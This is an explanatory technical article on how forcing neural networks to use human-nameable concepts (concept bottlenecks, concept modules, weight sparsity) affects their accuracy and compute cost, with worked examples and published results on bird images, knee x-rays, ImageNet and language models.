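# Accuracy and Capability Costs of Forcing AI Models to Use Human Concepts

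## What it means to force human concepts on a model, and how the cost is measured

Some methods for training neural networks tie the network's internal variables to concepts that people already have, such as the colour of a bird's wing or a bone spur in a knee x-ray. This is meant to let a person read and correct what the network computes on the way to its answer. The restriction may make the network less accurate than an unrestricted one, or mean that it needs more computing to reach the same accuracy. Published estimates of these effects differ widely, partly because researchers restrict different things, apply the restrictions more or less strictly, and compare the result with different models.

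A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list on. Each layer's list is the network's internal representation of the input at that stage. The numbers in the list are activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights little by little to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.

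Nothing in this procedure ties a neuron to a human category, because the loss scores only the output. Suppose a layer produces the list h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. Rotate h by any rotation R, and multiply by W·R⁻¹ instead of W, and the output is exactly the same. A variable for "striped wing" could sit on one axis or lie smeared across forty, and the loss would not register the difference. (The non-linear functions in real networks do favour some axes over others, but not necessarily axes that anyone has a name for.)

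The problem is worse because a network usually has more features to represent than neurons to hold them. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little loss, which is called superposition. hisku's essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes superposition as the natural equilibrium of ordinary training. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report that neurons in language models activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept, but they name superposition only as one hypothesised cause.

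Experiments can partly show how far ordinary networks miss human concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, on the activations of an ordinary bird-recognition network. The probes got 9.3% of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained to predict those attributes directly. Larger models may do better, since hisku points to work that uses linear probes to recover many human concepts from frontier language models. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present somewhere in the activations, not that the network uses it or that any single variable encodes it.

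### Where a constraint can act

Researchers in this field define a concept as a property that people can name and recognise, used as a variable inside a model. A concept constraint is any change to a model's architecture or training objective that makes its internal variables match concepts.

The most direct way to force human concepts on a model is to make the whole prediction pass through a narrow layer. Koh and colleagues take an existing network and resize one layer so that it has exactly as many neurons as there are concepts on a list. The first part of the network maps the input x to concept scores c, and the second maps c to the answer y without access to x. Another approach, used in concept whitening, keeps a layer at its full width and rotates its axes until some of them line up with chosen concepts. Information that fits none of these concepts can still travel along the remaining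 axes. A constraint can also be a penalty term added to the training loss, with the architecture unchanged. Disentanglement penalties, for example, push the model toward a representation in which each variable tracks one independent factor of variation in the data. Training can override such a penalty wherever the gain on the task is large enough.

Actual methods mix these. The joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues has both a narrow layer and a penalty. It minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how strict the constraint is. As λ goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and the network trains as an ordinary one does. As λ grows very large, training approaches learning the concepts first and then learning the answer from them. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for bird photographs and λ = 1 for knee x-rays, so even within one paper "a concept bottleneck" covers settings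 a hundredfold apart. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, released *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in June 2026. It describes a concept module that rewrites a language model's last internal state as a sum of concept vectors plus a leftover term, with several penalties to keep the leftover small. A loss of accuracy or capability measured at one setting does not carry over to a stricter or looser one.

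Forcing a model to use human concepts lets people inspect and correct its reasoning. A radiologist can check whether the model detected a narrowed joint space before it graded the arthritis as severe. If the "bone spur" it reported is an artefact of the image, she can change that one value and the model recomputes the grade. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, hope for oversight on a larger scale. hisku argues that misaligned goals form during training, so models must be designed from the start to have readable internals. All of these uses require the model's variables to match the concepts they are labelled with. Koh and colleagues warn that where a model predicts its concepts poorly, there is no reason to expect meaningful results from editing them.

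### The measures

The accuracy gap is the unconstrained model's task accuracy minus the constrained model's, in percentage points. In the 200-species bird task, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test images and their joint bottleneck at λ = 0.01 misclassified 19.9%, a gap of 2.4 points. Results varied across random seeds by 0.8 and 0.6 points respectively (two standard deviations), so the gap is larger than the noise. The accuracy gap needs to be reported with concept accuracy, because a model can give correct answers while getting the concepts wrong. Across the bottleneck designs tested in *Clarity* (2026), high task accuracy often came with low concept precision.

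Researchers measure language models on a finer scale. These models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a constrained model's loss is 0.1 nats higher, it gives the right token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, and researchers estimate only an upper bound on their loss. Losses in nats can therefore be compared between two diffusion models or between two left-to-right ("autoregressive") models, but not between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one.

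It is hard to judge whether a 0.1 nat increase in loss is large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which tests a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features chosen from 16 million. They put the re-expressed activations back into GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and measured how much its predictions worsened. The tool scored 98.2% on an older scale that uses the damage from setting the activations to zero as its baseline, which seems nearly perfect. They preferred to measure how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, which was 10% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 had not been trained under a concept constraint, so this figure doesn't estimate the effect of one, but the two results show how much the choice of scale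 matters.

The compute-equivalent cost is the factor by which training compute must rise for the constrained model to match the unconstrained model's loss. The largest figure of this kind comes from weight-sparse training, a related technique that Gao and colleagues studied in 2025. It forces most weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. It names no concepts in advance, although many of the resulting neurons track simple ones, such as how deeply a list is nested. These models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. A factor for training compute leaves out the compute for running the model, which a developer pays for every time someone uses it. The factor can also vary within a single technique. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the weight-sparse results as a frontier,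 along which more sparsity makes a model easier to analyze but worse at its task.

None of these measures includes the cost of labelling the data. The bird dataset has 112 attributes for 11,788 photographs, and the labels were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For the x-rays, radiologists had graded ten clinical variables. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* because very few real datasets come with concept labels. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that vision-language models, which relate images to text, can now supply labels in place of people.

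For language models, machine labelling is the only practical route. The August edition of the Guide Labs report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), describes how a 24-billion-parameter model (parameters are the weights and other adjustable numbers) wrote free-form tags for 44 million passages. Clustering and merging reduced some 14 million distinct tags to a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then labelled 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, that last step takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Other models can reuse the labels. On a five-point scale of relevance to the passage, a judging model gave the smaller model's labels 2.94 on average, against 3.50 for concepts derived from the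 original tags.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Each of these measures compares the constrained model with an unconstrained one. Ideally, the two have the same backbone (the main body of the network, to which the constraint is added), training data and compute, and equal effort goes into tuning their settings. Otherwise, the gap between them reflects other differences as well as the constraint.

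Koh and colleagues come close to this. Their control is the same network trained without the concept loss. Ordinary networks do not have a layer as narrow as the concept list, so the team also trained a version without the narrow layer to check whether it handicapped the control. That version misclassified 17.3% of the birds and the control 17.5%, so the narrow layer made little difference. Tuning is harder to equalise. The constrained model has an additional setting to search over, λ, and a team may well spend more time on its own method than on the baseline. But developers have also spent years refining training recipes for unconstrained models, which biases the comparison the other way.

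Equal compute also needs a definition. If both models are trained on the same number of tokens, the constrained one uses more compute because its concept layers need operations of their own. Madsen and colleagues count those operations (though not the labelling) and hold data, optimiser and training schedule constant, so that only the concept module differs within each pair. At 10 million parameters the module makes up about 89% of the model, so they gave the models with concepts somewhat larger budgets. Two of the four budgets are the same for both models in a pair, and at the other two the gap has to be estimated from fitted curves.

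A comparison with somebody else's model is much weaker evidence. Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, which was trained with about twice the compute. Steerling averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 for LLaMA 2. But Steerling is a diffusion model and LLaMA 2 is not, and Steerling's later training used a mixture enriched with code and mathematics. Its lead comes entirely from one test of school mathematics, where it scores 44.4 against 13.1. Without that test, LLaMA 2 is ahead by about one point. Such a comparison can show that a constrained model is usable, but it cannot isolate the constraint's effect on performance.

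### From a loss gap to a compute factor

Converting a loss gap into compute requires a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training compute rises. For its plain autoregressive models, those without a concept module, Guide Labs fitted L = a·C^(−0.06), where L is the loss, C the compute and a a constant. Suppose a constrained model follows a parallel curve whose loss is 1% higher at every budget. To close the gap, it needs k times as much compute, where k^(−0.06) = 1/1.01, so k = 1.01^(1/0.06), or about 1.18. If the loss is 3% higher, k = 1.03^(1/0.06), or about 1.64. Because the exponent is small, slight differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. The Guide Labs runs could miss their target budget by up to 15%, but a miss that large shifts the loss by only about 0.8%.

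The simple law is flawed because it implies that enough compute would reduce loss to zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so some loss is irreducible, and compute can reduce only the loss above that floor. In a separate fit, Guide Labs estimates the floor for its plain autoregressive models at 1.857 nats, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. The table shows how such a floor changes the conversion. It uses a curve with the same slope as the simple law at a loss of 3.0 nats, which is within the range of the company's small models. The loss of 2.2 nats represents a much larger model on the same curve.

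| Constrained model's loss is higher by | Simple law | With floor, at 3.0 nats | With floor, at 2.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18× | 1.18× | 1.48× |
| 3% | 1.64× | 1.62× | 3.1× |
| 10% | 4.9× | 4.4× | 23× |

At the scale of the small models, the two laws nearly agree, and the simple conversion is good enough for gaps of a few per cent. Closer to the floor, the same percentage gap takes far more compute to close, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The exact factors depend on where the floor lies, and the interval for it is wide. The calculation also assumes that both models have the same floor. If a constraint raises the floor, because the permitted concepts leave out information that the task requires, then a large enough unconstrained model reaches a loss that the constrained one cannot match with any amount of compute.

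## Why a restriction to human concepts can lower accuracy, and when it need not

Information theory shows how much information a constrained model must lose when its concepts leave out something the answer depends on. The entropy of the answer y is the uncertainty about it before seeing the input x, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The mutual information I(x;y) is the average amount by which seeing x reduces the uncertainty about y. The final step of a concept bottleneck receives only the concepts c, which are computed from x, so I(c;y) ≤ I(x;y). The two are equal if the concepts keep everything in the input that bears on the answer. Otherwise, some of that information is lost, and no final step can restore it, however large or well trained.

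Suppose four bird species, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and every photograph shows the species clearly. The concept list covers only wing colour and crests. Species A has red wings and B has a crest, but C and D both have brown wings and no crest. A model that classifies from the photograph can identify every bird, but one that uses only the concepts has to guess between C and D. It can get every A and B right, which is half the birds, and on average half of the rest, so its best possible accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

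The photograph carries 2 bits of information about the species, and the concepts carry 1.5. The constrained model's lowest possible loss is therefore higher by exactly half a bit (about 0.35 nats), however much compute it uses. The drop in accuracy also depends on how common the confusable species are. If C made up 40% of the birds and D 10%, a model that always guessed C when it couldn't tell the two apart would be right 90% of the time. Adding a concept that separates C from D, such as bill length, would remove the ceiling.

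Concept completeness is the degree to which the chosen concepts carry the information needed for the task. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimates it by training a small network, or decoder, to recover a model's predictions from the concept scores. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) writes the main term of the completeness score as the accuracy of the best possible decoder. A trained decoder may be worse than the best one, so a low score can result from a weak decoder as well as from concepts that lack needed information.

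In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained a final step to predict the label from the true values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from essentially 100% to between 66% and 84%. With the full list of concepts for the bird photographs, it named the right species every time, which suggests that bottleneck models' errors on that dataset come from something other than missing concepts.

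The ceiling is strict only if the model passes concepts to the final step as yes-or-no values. A graded score can carry extra information. For example, the model could score "brown-winged" as 0.93 for species C and 0.97 for species D, and the final step could use the difference to tell them apart. Such leakage restores accuracy, but the score no longer represents only the named concept.

Large language models that use human concepts are usually designed to let some information bypass those concepts. In Guide Labs' concept module, a leftover term carries this information, so the accuracy ceiling does not apply to it. Without that term, the ceiling would limit accuracy a great deal, because predicting the next word depends on grammar, spelling and details such as the name of someone mentioned three pages earlier. A list of topics cannot determine whether the next word is "is" or "was".

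### Errors in the concepts and in the final step

A complete list of concepts can still lead to wrong answers, because the model has to recognise the concepts first. Two yes/no concepts are enough to tell four species apart. If the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets both right only about 90% of the time. With ten concepts, it needs 99% accuracy on each to get them all right as often. This puts the constrained model at a disadvantage only if the concepts are harder to recognise than the answer. Errors also matter less when concepts overlap, since several correct ones can outweigh a wrong one.

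The final step can also reduce accuracy. Designers often make it linear, adding up the concepts with fixed weights, so that people can see how much each one counts. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds, and all four combinations are equally common. A weighted sum with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right, so accuracy is limited to 75%, as with the four bird species, even though here the concepts fully determine the answer.

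In experiments too, low accuracy alone doesn't show whether concepts are missing or the final step is too simple. When Parisini and colleagues changed three synthetic tasks so that the answer was no longer a linear function of the concepts, the accuracy of a linear final step trained on the true concepts dropped from 100% to between 69% and 86%, much the same range as when they removed concepts. They recommend training several final steps on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible step recovers the accuracy, the linear form caused the loss. If even very complex steps fail, the list of concepts is incomplete, and they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model unless more labelled concepts are available.

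In Guide Labs' models, the concept module acts on the last internal state, so little computation follows it. The earlier layers, which the constraint does not affect, have to work out how concepts interact. Limits on the final step therefore probably matter less in these models than in ones that do much of their reasoning after the bottleneck. However, people can also read less of the computation.

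### How a restriction can raise accuracy

The ceiling concerns the best model that a restriction allows, but training on limited data usually finds a worse one, and the shortfall tends to grow with the number of models training can choose from. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse this shortfall without defining interpretability. They suppose that somebody has judged each model in H, the set of all models that training could produce, as interpretable or not. The interpretable models form a subset, H_I. Training then picks the model with the fewest errors on the training examples, either from H or from H_I.

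The chosen model's error rate on new inputs has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a finite sample, which can favour one that fits the examples by luck. Since H_I lies inside H, the restriction cannot lower the approximation error and may raise it. But a smaller set offers fewer chances of a lucky fit. Up to a constant, the estimation error is at most about √(V/m), where m is the number of training examples and V is the set's VC dimension, the size of the largest group of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. V is never larger for H_I than for H, so the restriction does not raise this bound.

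Suppose, ignoring constants, that V is 1,000 for all models and 100 for the interpretable ones, and that the restriction raises the approximation error by 2 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, the estimation term is 10 points without the restriction and about 3 with it, so the restricted model's total error is about 5 points lower. With 10 million examples, the estimation terms fall to 1 point and 0.3, and the restricted model's total error is 1.3 points higher. The total errors are equal at around 1.2 million examples.

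These figures are upper bounds, and a smaller bound on luck does not guarantee a lower error. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies the same reasoning to concept bottlenecks with an extra constraint and states this caveat. The advantage can reverse if the best unrestricted model makes almost no errors. Its estimation error may then shrink like V/m, which in the example is 1 point at 100,000 examples, less than the restricted model's 3.

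Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a tighter restriction can improve accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares two ways of limiting what the concepts retain about the input. The one with explicit control over that information predicted both the concepts and the classes more accurately. However, the comparison covers only constrained models, so it doesn't show that either is more accurate than an unconstrained one.

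A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. For example, people can easily read a rule that answers "yes" if any of three conditions holds, where each condition is a list of facts that must all be true. But Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form, even from data that follow one exactly, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm may return an equivalent rule built from triples of facts. With 100 facts there are 8 million such triples, so hardly anyone could read the result. Here the restriction makes learning computationally harder but leaves the approximation error unchanged.

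Restricting a language model to human concepts offers little statistical benefit during its main training. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the benefit disappears once the data far exceed the capacity of the larger, unrestricted set of models, and Steerling-8B's training compute implies well over a hundred tokens per parameter. However, parameters are only a rough guide to capacity, and the analysis covers yes/no classification, not text. A benefit is more plausible when a developer adapts a language model to a narrow task with a few hundred labelled examples. The theory also requires that what counts as interpretable be decided independently of the training sample, which would not be the case if the concept library were drawn from the training text.

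### The argument from many good models

The approximation error need not rise if an interpretable model is among the best ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this happens often, and calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She reasons that when data are finite, many models often score almost equally well even though they predict differently. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some models that a simpler function can approximate closely, and therefore an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate.

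Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data, which improved predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

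Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the argument into theorems. Suppose some simple model has a true loss within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with 99% probability, the best simple model's training loss exceeds the best complex model's true loss by at most γ plus a sampling term. That term is about 0.015 for 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1. Nobody can directly check that such a simple model exists, because true losses are unknown. To show when one is likely to exist, Semenova, Rudin and Parr treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models have a true loss within γ of the best, a sample of 526 is enough for this bound to hold with 99% probability.

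Concept-constrained models all lack the same information, so they are nothing like a random sample of models. In the example of the four bird species, no model that uses only the concepts can exceed 75% accuracy, so a Rashomon set of models near 100% contains none of them, however large the set is. Semenova and colleagues give more realistic conditions: the loss must be smooth, and the simple class must contain a close approximation to every model in the complex class. An incomplete concept list violates the second condition. Rudin's conclusion is also too weak to cover concept constraints. She allows the definition of interpretability to vary by domain, and the model in her image example compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, without any concepts named in advance.

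The argument is stronger when outcomes are noisy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links noisy data to larger Rashomon ratios (the share of all models that are good) and to better results from simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends using interpretable models by default when outcomes are noisy and such models have done well on similar problems. For other tasks, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, running several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

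Language modelling fails this test because no decision tree or logistic regression predicts text nearly as well as a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Text is noisy, but training sets of trillions of tokens can distinguish models whose losses differ by a small fraction of a nat. This weakens the premise that the data leave the choice of model open.

A constraint that only selects among equivalent forms of the same function does not, in principle, lower accuracy. A function has infinitely many such forms, since a network's internal representation can be rotated without changing its output. People may find a classifier interpretable in one form and not in another, which is why Dziugaite and colleagues define H as a set of representations. But a rotation preserves angles, so it can put several concepts on separate axes only if their directions are already at right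 angles, and in a large network they may not be.

### Superposition and the cost of one meaning per neuron

At most d directions can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions, so they have to overlap. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by arrows 120° apart. If one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the other two, so the active feature is easy to identify. If two are active, the reading along each of their arrows falls to 0.5, and if all three are active, the readings cancel to zero. Giving each feature its own neuron would prevent this interference, but two neurons could then represent only two of the three features.

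Giving each neuron a single meaning seems bound to lower performance at a fixed size. If ordinary training packs in more features than neurons because this lowers the loss, a network with one feature per neuron has to drop the extra features or add neurons. Ten times as many features would need layers ten times as wide, with a hundred times as many weights between them. Adding neurons may never solve the problem, because a network can keep splitting its features more finely for small gains. And if a network with one meaning per neuron appears to match an ordinary one of the same size, some of its features may have moved somewhere researchers aren't looking.

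Small artificial networks behave this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a toy model in which features outnumber neurons and differ in importance, and the network represents more of them as they become rarer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the network in this model represents only some of the features until it reaches a critical width, above which every feature gets a direction and the loss falls in inverse proportion to width. The researchers who introduced the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) expect superposition to occur in real networks, but are much less certain about the geometry they found.

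The evidence for large language models is indirect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues predicted that loss falls as 1/width when superposition is strong. In open-weight language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. A stronger test would check whether interference between features predicts how the loss changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that neurons with several unrelated meanings do not prove superposition, and that feature-extraction tools can find interpretable features even without superposition.

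The idea of a fixed size is also ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more neurons than it runs for that token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron in such a model often detects a concept almost as well as a larger group does, whereas ordinary models need many neurons. The single neuron might still respond to things that the researchers did not probe. In weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. The circuits they extracted, the smallest parts of the network that can do a given task, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar loss. So a change of architecture can improve the trade-off at a given size, though weight-sparse models need far more compute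 to achieve this.

Researchers disagree on the direction of the effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one group that improved performance by making neurons less specific, and another that found more specific neurons in models with greater capacity. The second finding could arise because larger models have more neurons to spare, so making neurons more specific could still lower performance in a model of fixed size.

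The argument applies to constraints that reserve a neuron, or an axis at right angles to the others, for each concept. A model can also represent named concepts as overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to re-express GPT-4's activations, already represent features this way, and *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they separate features without removing superposition from the model. A concept module with overlapping vectors can therefore hold more concepts than the hidden state has dimensions, if few are active at once.

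## Concept bottleneck models: the accuracy gap in image tasks

A concept bottleneck model scores the input on a list of concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Researchers first tested such models on images for which experts had already listed the relevant features. Later they took the concepts from language models or from the image networks themselves.

### From photograph to concept scores to species

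Koh and colleagues built one of these models for CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a dataset of 200 bird species. An image network turns a photograph x into 112 logits, one for each attribute on the list. A logit is a score that can take any value, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability. A logit of 2 for "red wing" becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. A single linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, using a different set of weights for each, and picks the species with the highest total. The model can be written as ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ), where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the answer from them. In the model for knee x-rays, g scores ten graded signs of arthritis and f is a small three-layer network that outputs the severity.

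Training requires a concept label c and an answer y for every image. The concept loss measures how far the predicted ĉ is from c, and the task loss measures how far the predicted ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training with these two losses.

The independent scheme trains g on the concept loss and f on the task loss, separately. It trains f on the true concept labels, but in use f receives g's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from f's training data.

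The sequential scheme trains g the same way, then trains f on g's predictions. This lets f put less weight on attributes that g often gets wrong, but the concept scores stay fixed while f trains.

The joint scheme constrains the model least of the three because it trains both parts at once, on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so both losses shape the concept scores. For example, slightly distorting the "bill length" score might help to separate two gull species. Training will distort the score if doing so lowers the task loss by more than λ times the rise in the concept loss.

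### Results on birds and knee x-rays

Concept bottlenecks had existed for about a decade by then. Versions from 2009 recognised faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them, which gave concept-based models a reputation for inaccuracy. Koh and colleagues built both kinds of model on the same modern networks. For the x-rays they report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual grades on a scale from 0 to 3.

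| Training scheme | Birds misclassified | X-ray error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck (λ = 0.01 for birds, 1 for x-rays) | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concept loss | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network that also predicts concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the bird task, the accuracy gap is 2.4 points for the joint bottleneck and 6.5 to 6.8 points for the two stricter ones. The looser constraint removes almost two thirds of the gap without increasing the average concept error (3.1%, against 3.4% for the stricter models). When the team fed probabilities instead of logits into the joint model's final step, its classification error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which doubled the gap. The team suspects that converting logits to probabilities makes the model harder to train.

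On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks were more accurate than the standard network, by more than the variation between random seeds. The network in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts as a side task, but its answer did not have to pass through them. It also beat the standard network, and its error differed from the joint bottleneck's by less than the seed variation. Most of the benefit on x-rays therefore seems to come from the additional labels, with little effect from the bottleneck itself. On the birds, the joint bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate than the network that also had the concept labels, a larger gap than against the standard network.

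The concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed. With about 5,300 x-rays, roughly a quarter of the full training set of 21,340, the sequential bottleneck graded knees about as well as the standard network did with all of them. But each of those x-rays came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck used up to 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 for the standard network. Koh and colleagues see this as a good trade in medicine, where a new x-ray may involve an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already reading one can note a few more things. The labels helped much less on the birds. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard network when there were few photographs, and the two stricter bottlenecks were less accurate than both at every data size.

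A simplified case shows when to expect a saving. Suppose the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. The input has d dimensions, there are k concepts, and the noise in the concepts and the answer has variances σ_C² and σ_Y². As the training data grow, Koh and colleagues prove, the independent bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible model) is at most

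((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times the excess error of an ordinary regression. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the ratio is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it is about 0.5, and with as many concepts as input dimensions it is 1, so nothing is gained. The calculation assumes that the concept list is complete.

The gap can also reverse when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared against one kind of background in training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as wing colour, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and the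 bottleneck relied less on the background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every concept list to have the same effect.

A model with a small accuracy gap may still not improve when people correct its concepts. In the x-ray task, replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when the team trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, the setting used for the birds, replacing its concepts with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate. The independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but became the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected.

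### Why these two tasks suit the method

In both tasks, experts had identified the relevant concepts long before anyone trained a network. Radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking for bone spurs, narrowed joint space and similar signs, so these concepts nearly define the grade. Birders developed field marks to tell species apart.

The researchers also adjusted the data to suit the concepts. The x-ray archive records 18 signs in addition to the grade. The team dropped eight that were too rare for the network to learn and that made the grading less accurate when included. Radiologists had assessed most signs only in patients with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee, so the concepts could not separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1. The team therefore merged the two grades, which removed a distinction that would have limited the bottleneck's accuracy.

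The bird dataset came with 312 attributes, and the team kept the 112 that a majority vote assigned to at least ten species. The vote gives every bird of a species the same labels, even for attributes hidden in the photograph, so the labels work as a code for the species. The results are weak evidence about tasks in which people have not agreed on what matters.

### Concepts from language models

In 2023, two designs removed most of the need for labelled concepts. One, the post-hoc bottleneck, starts with an already trained network. For each concept, it finds a direction in the network's activations that separates a few example images with the concept from others without it. The final step uses only an image's positions along these directions. If the network is CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, a concept's name can replace the example images.

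A label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from a language model, GPT-3, which proposes visual features for each class name. Filters remove features that are too long, too similar to one another or too close to the class name. A linear layer then learns to reproduce CLIP's estimate of how well each concept fits each image. This method made it possible to build bottlenecks for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and no hand-labelled concepts.

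In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy gap of label-free bottlenecks while controlling how many concepts each decision relies on. A concept's contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight. They counted how many of the largest contributions make up 95% of the total, and adjusted a penalty on the weights until the average count reached a target. Without this control, a final step with enough concepts can reconstruct the network's original features, and random words work almost as well as real concepts.

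With an average of five concepts per decision, the label-free bottleneck classified 58.1% of CUB bird images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the network it was built on. On ImageNet it scored 62.2%, compared with 76.2%. The gaps shrink from 18.6 to 5.6 points on CUB and from 14.0 to 7.1 points on ImageNet when results are averaged over targets from 5 to 30 concepts. A gap reported for this design is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts each decision may use.

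*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness. In many recent bottlenecks, the concept layer and the final step are both linear, so together they amount to a single matrix applied to the image features. The paper's ImageNet100 model (100 of the ImageNet classes) has 4,751 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 network produces, so the concept layer need not lose any information and the final step can undo it. Tapli and colleagues prevented this by putting a non-linear function inside the concept predictor, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from 88.0% to 82.3%. A linear probe trained to classify the images from the same features scored 91.3%, so the gap grew from 3.3 to 9.0 points once the model really depended on its concepts.

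To recover some of the loss, they used distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The final layer learned to match the linear probe's scores for all the classes as well as the correct label. For a photograph of a husky, the probe might also assign a good deal of probability to "Eskimo dog", which gives the final layer more information than the label alone. Accuracy rose to 85.5% on ImageNet100, closing about a third of the gap to the probe. On Places365, a set of scenes in 365 categories, it rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the probe's 47.3%.

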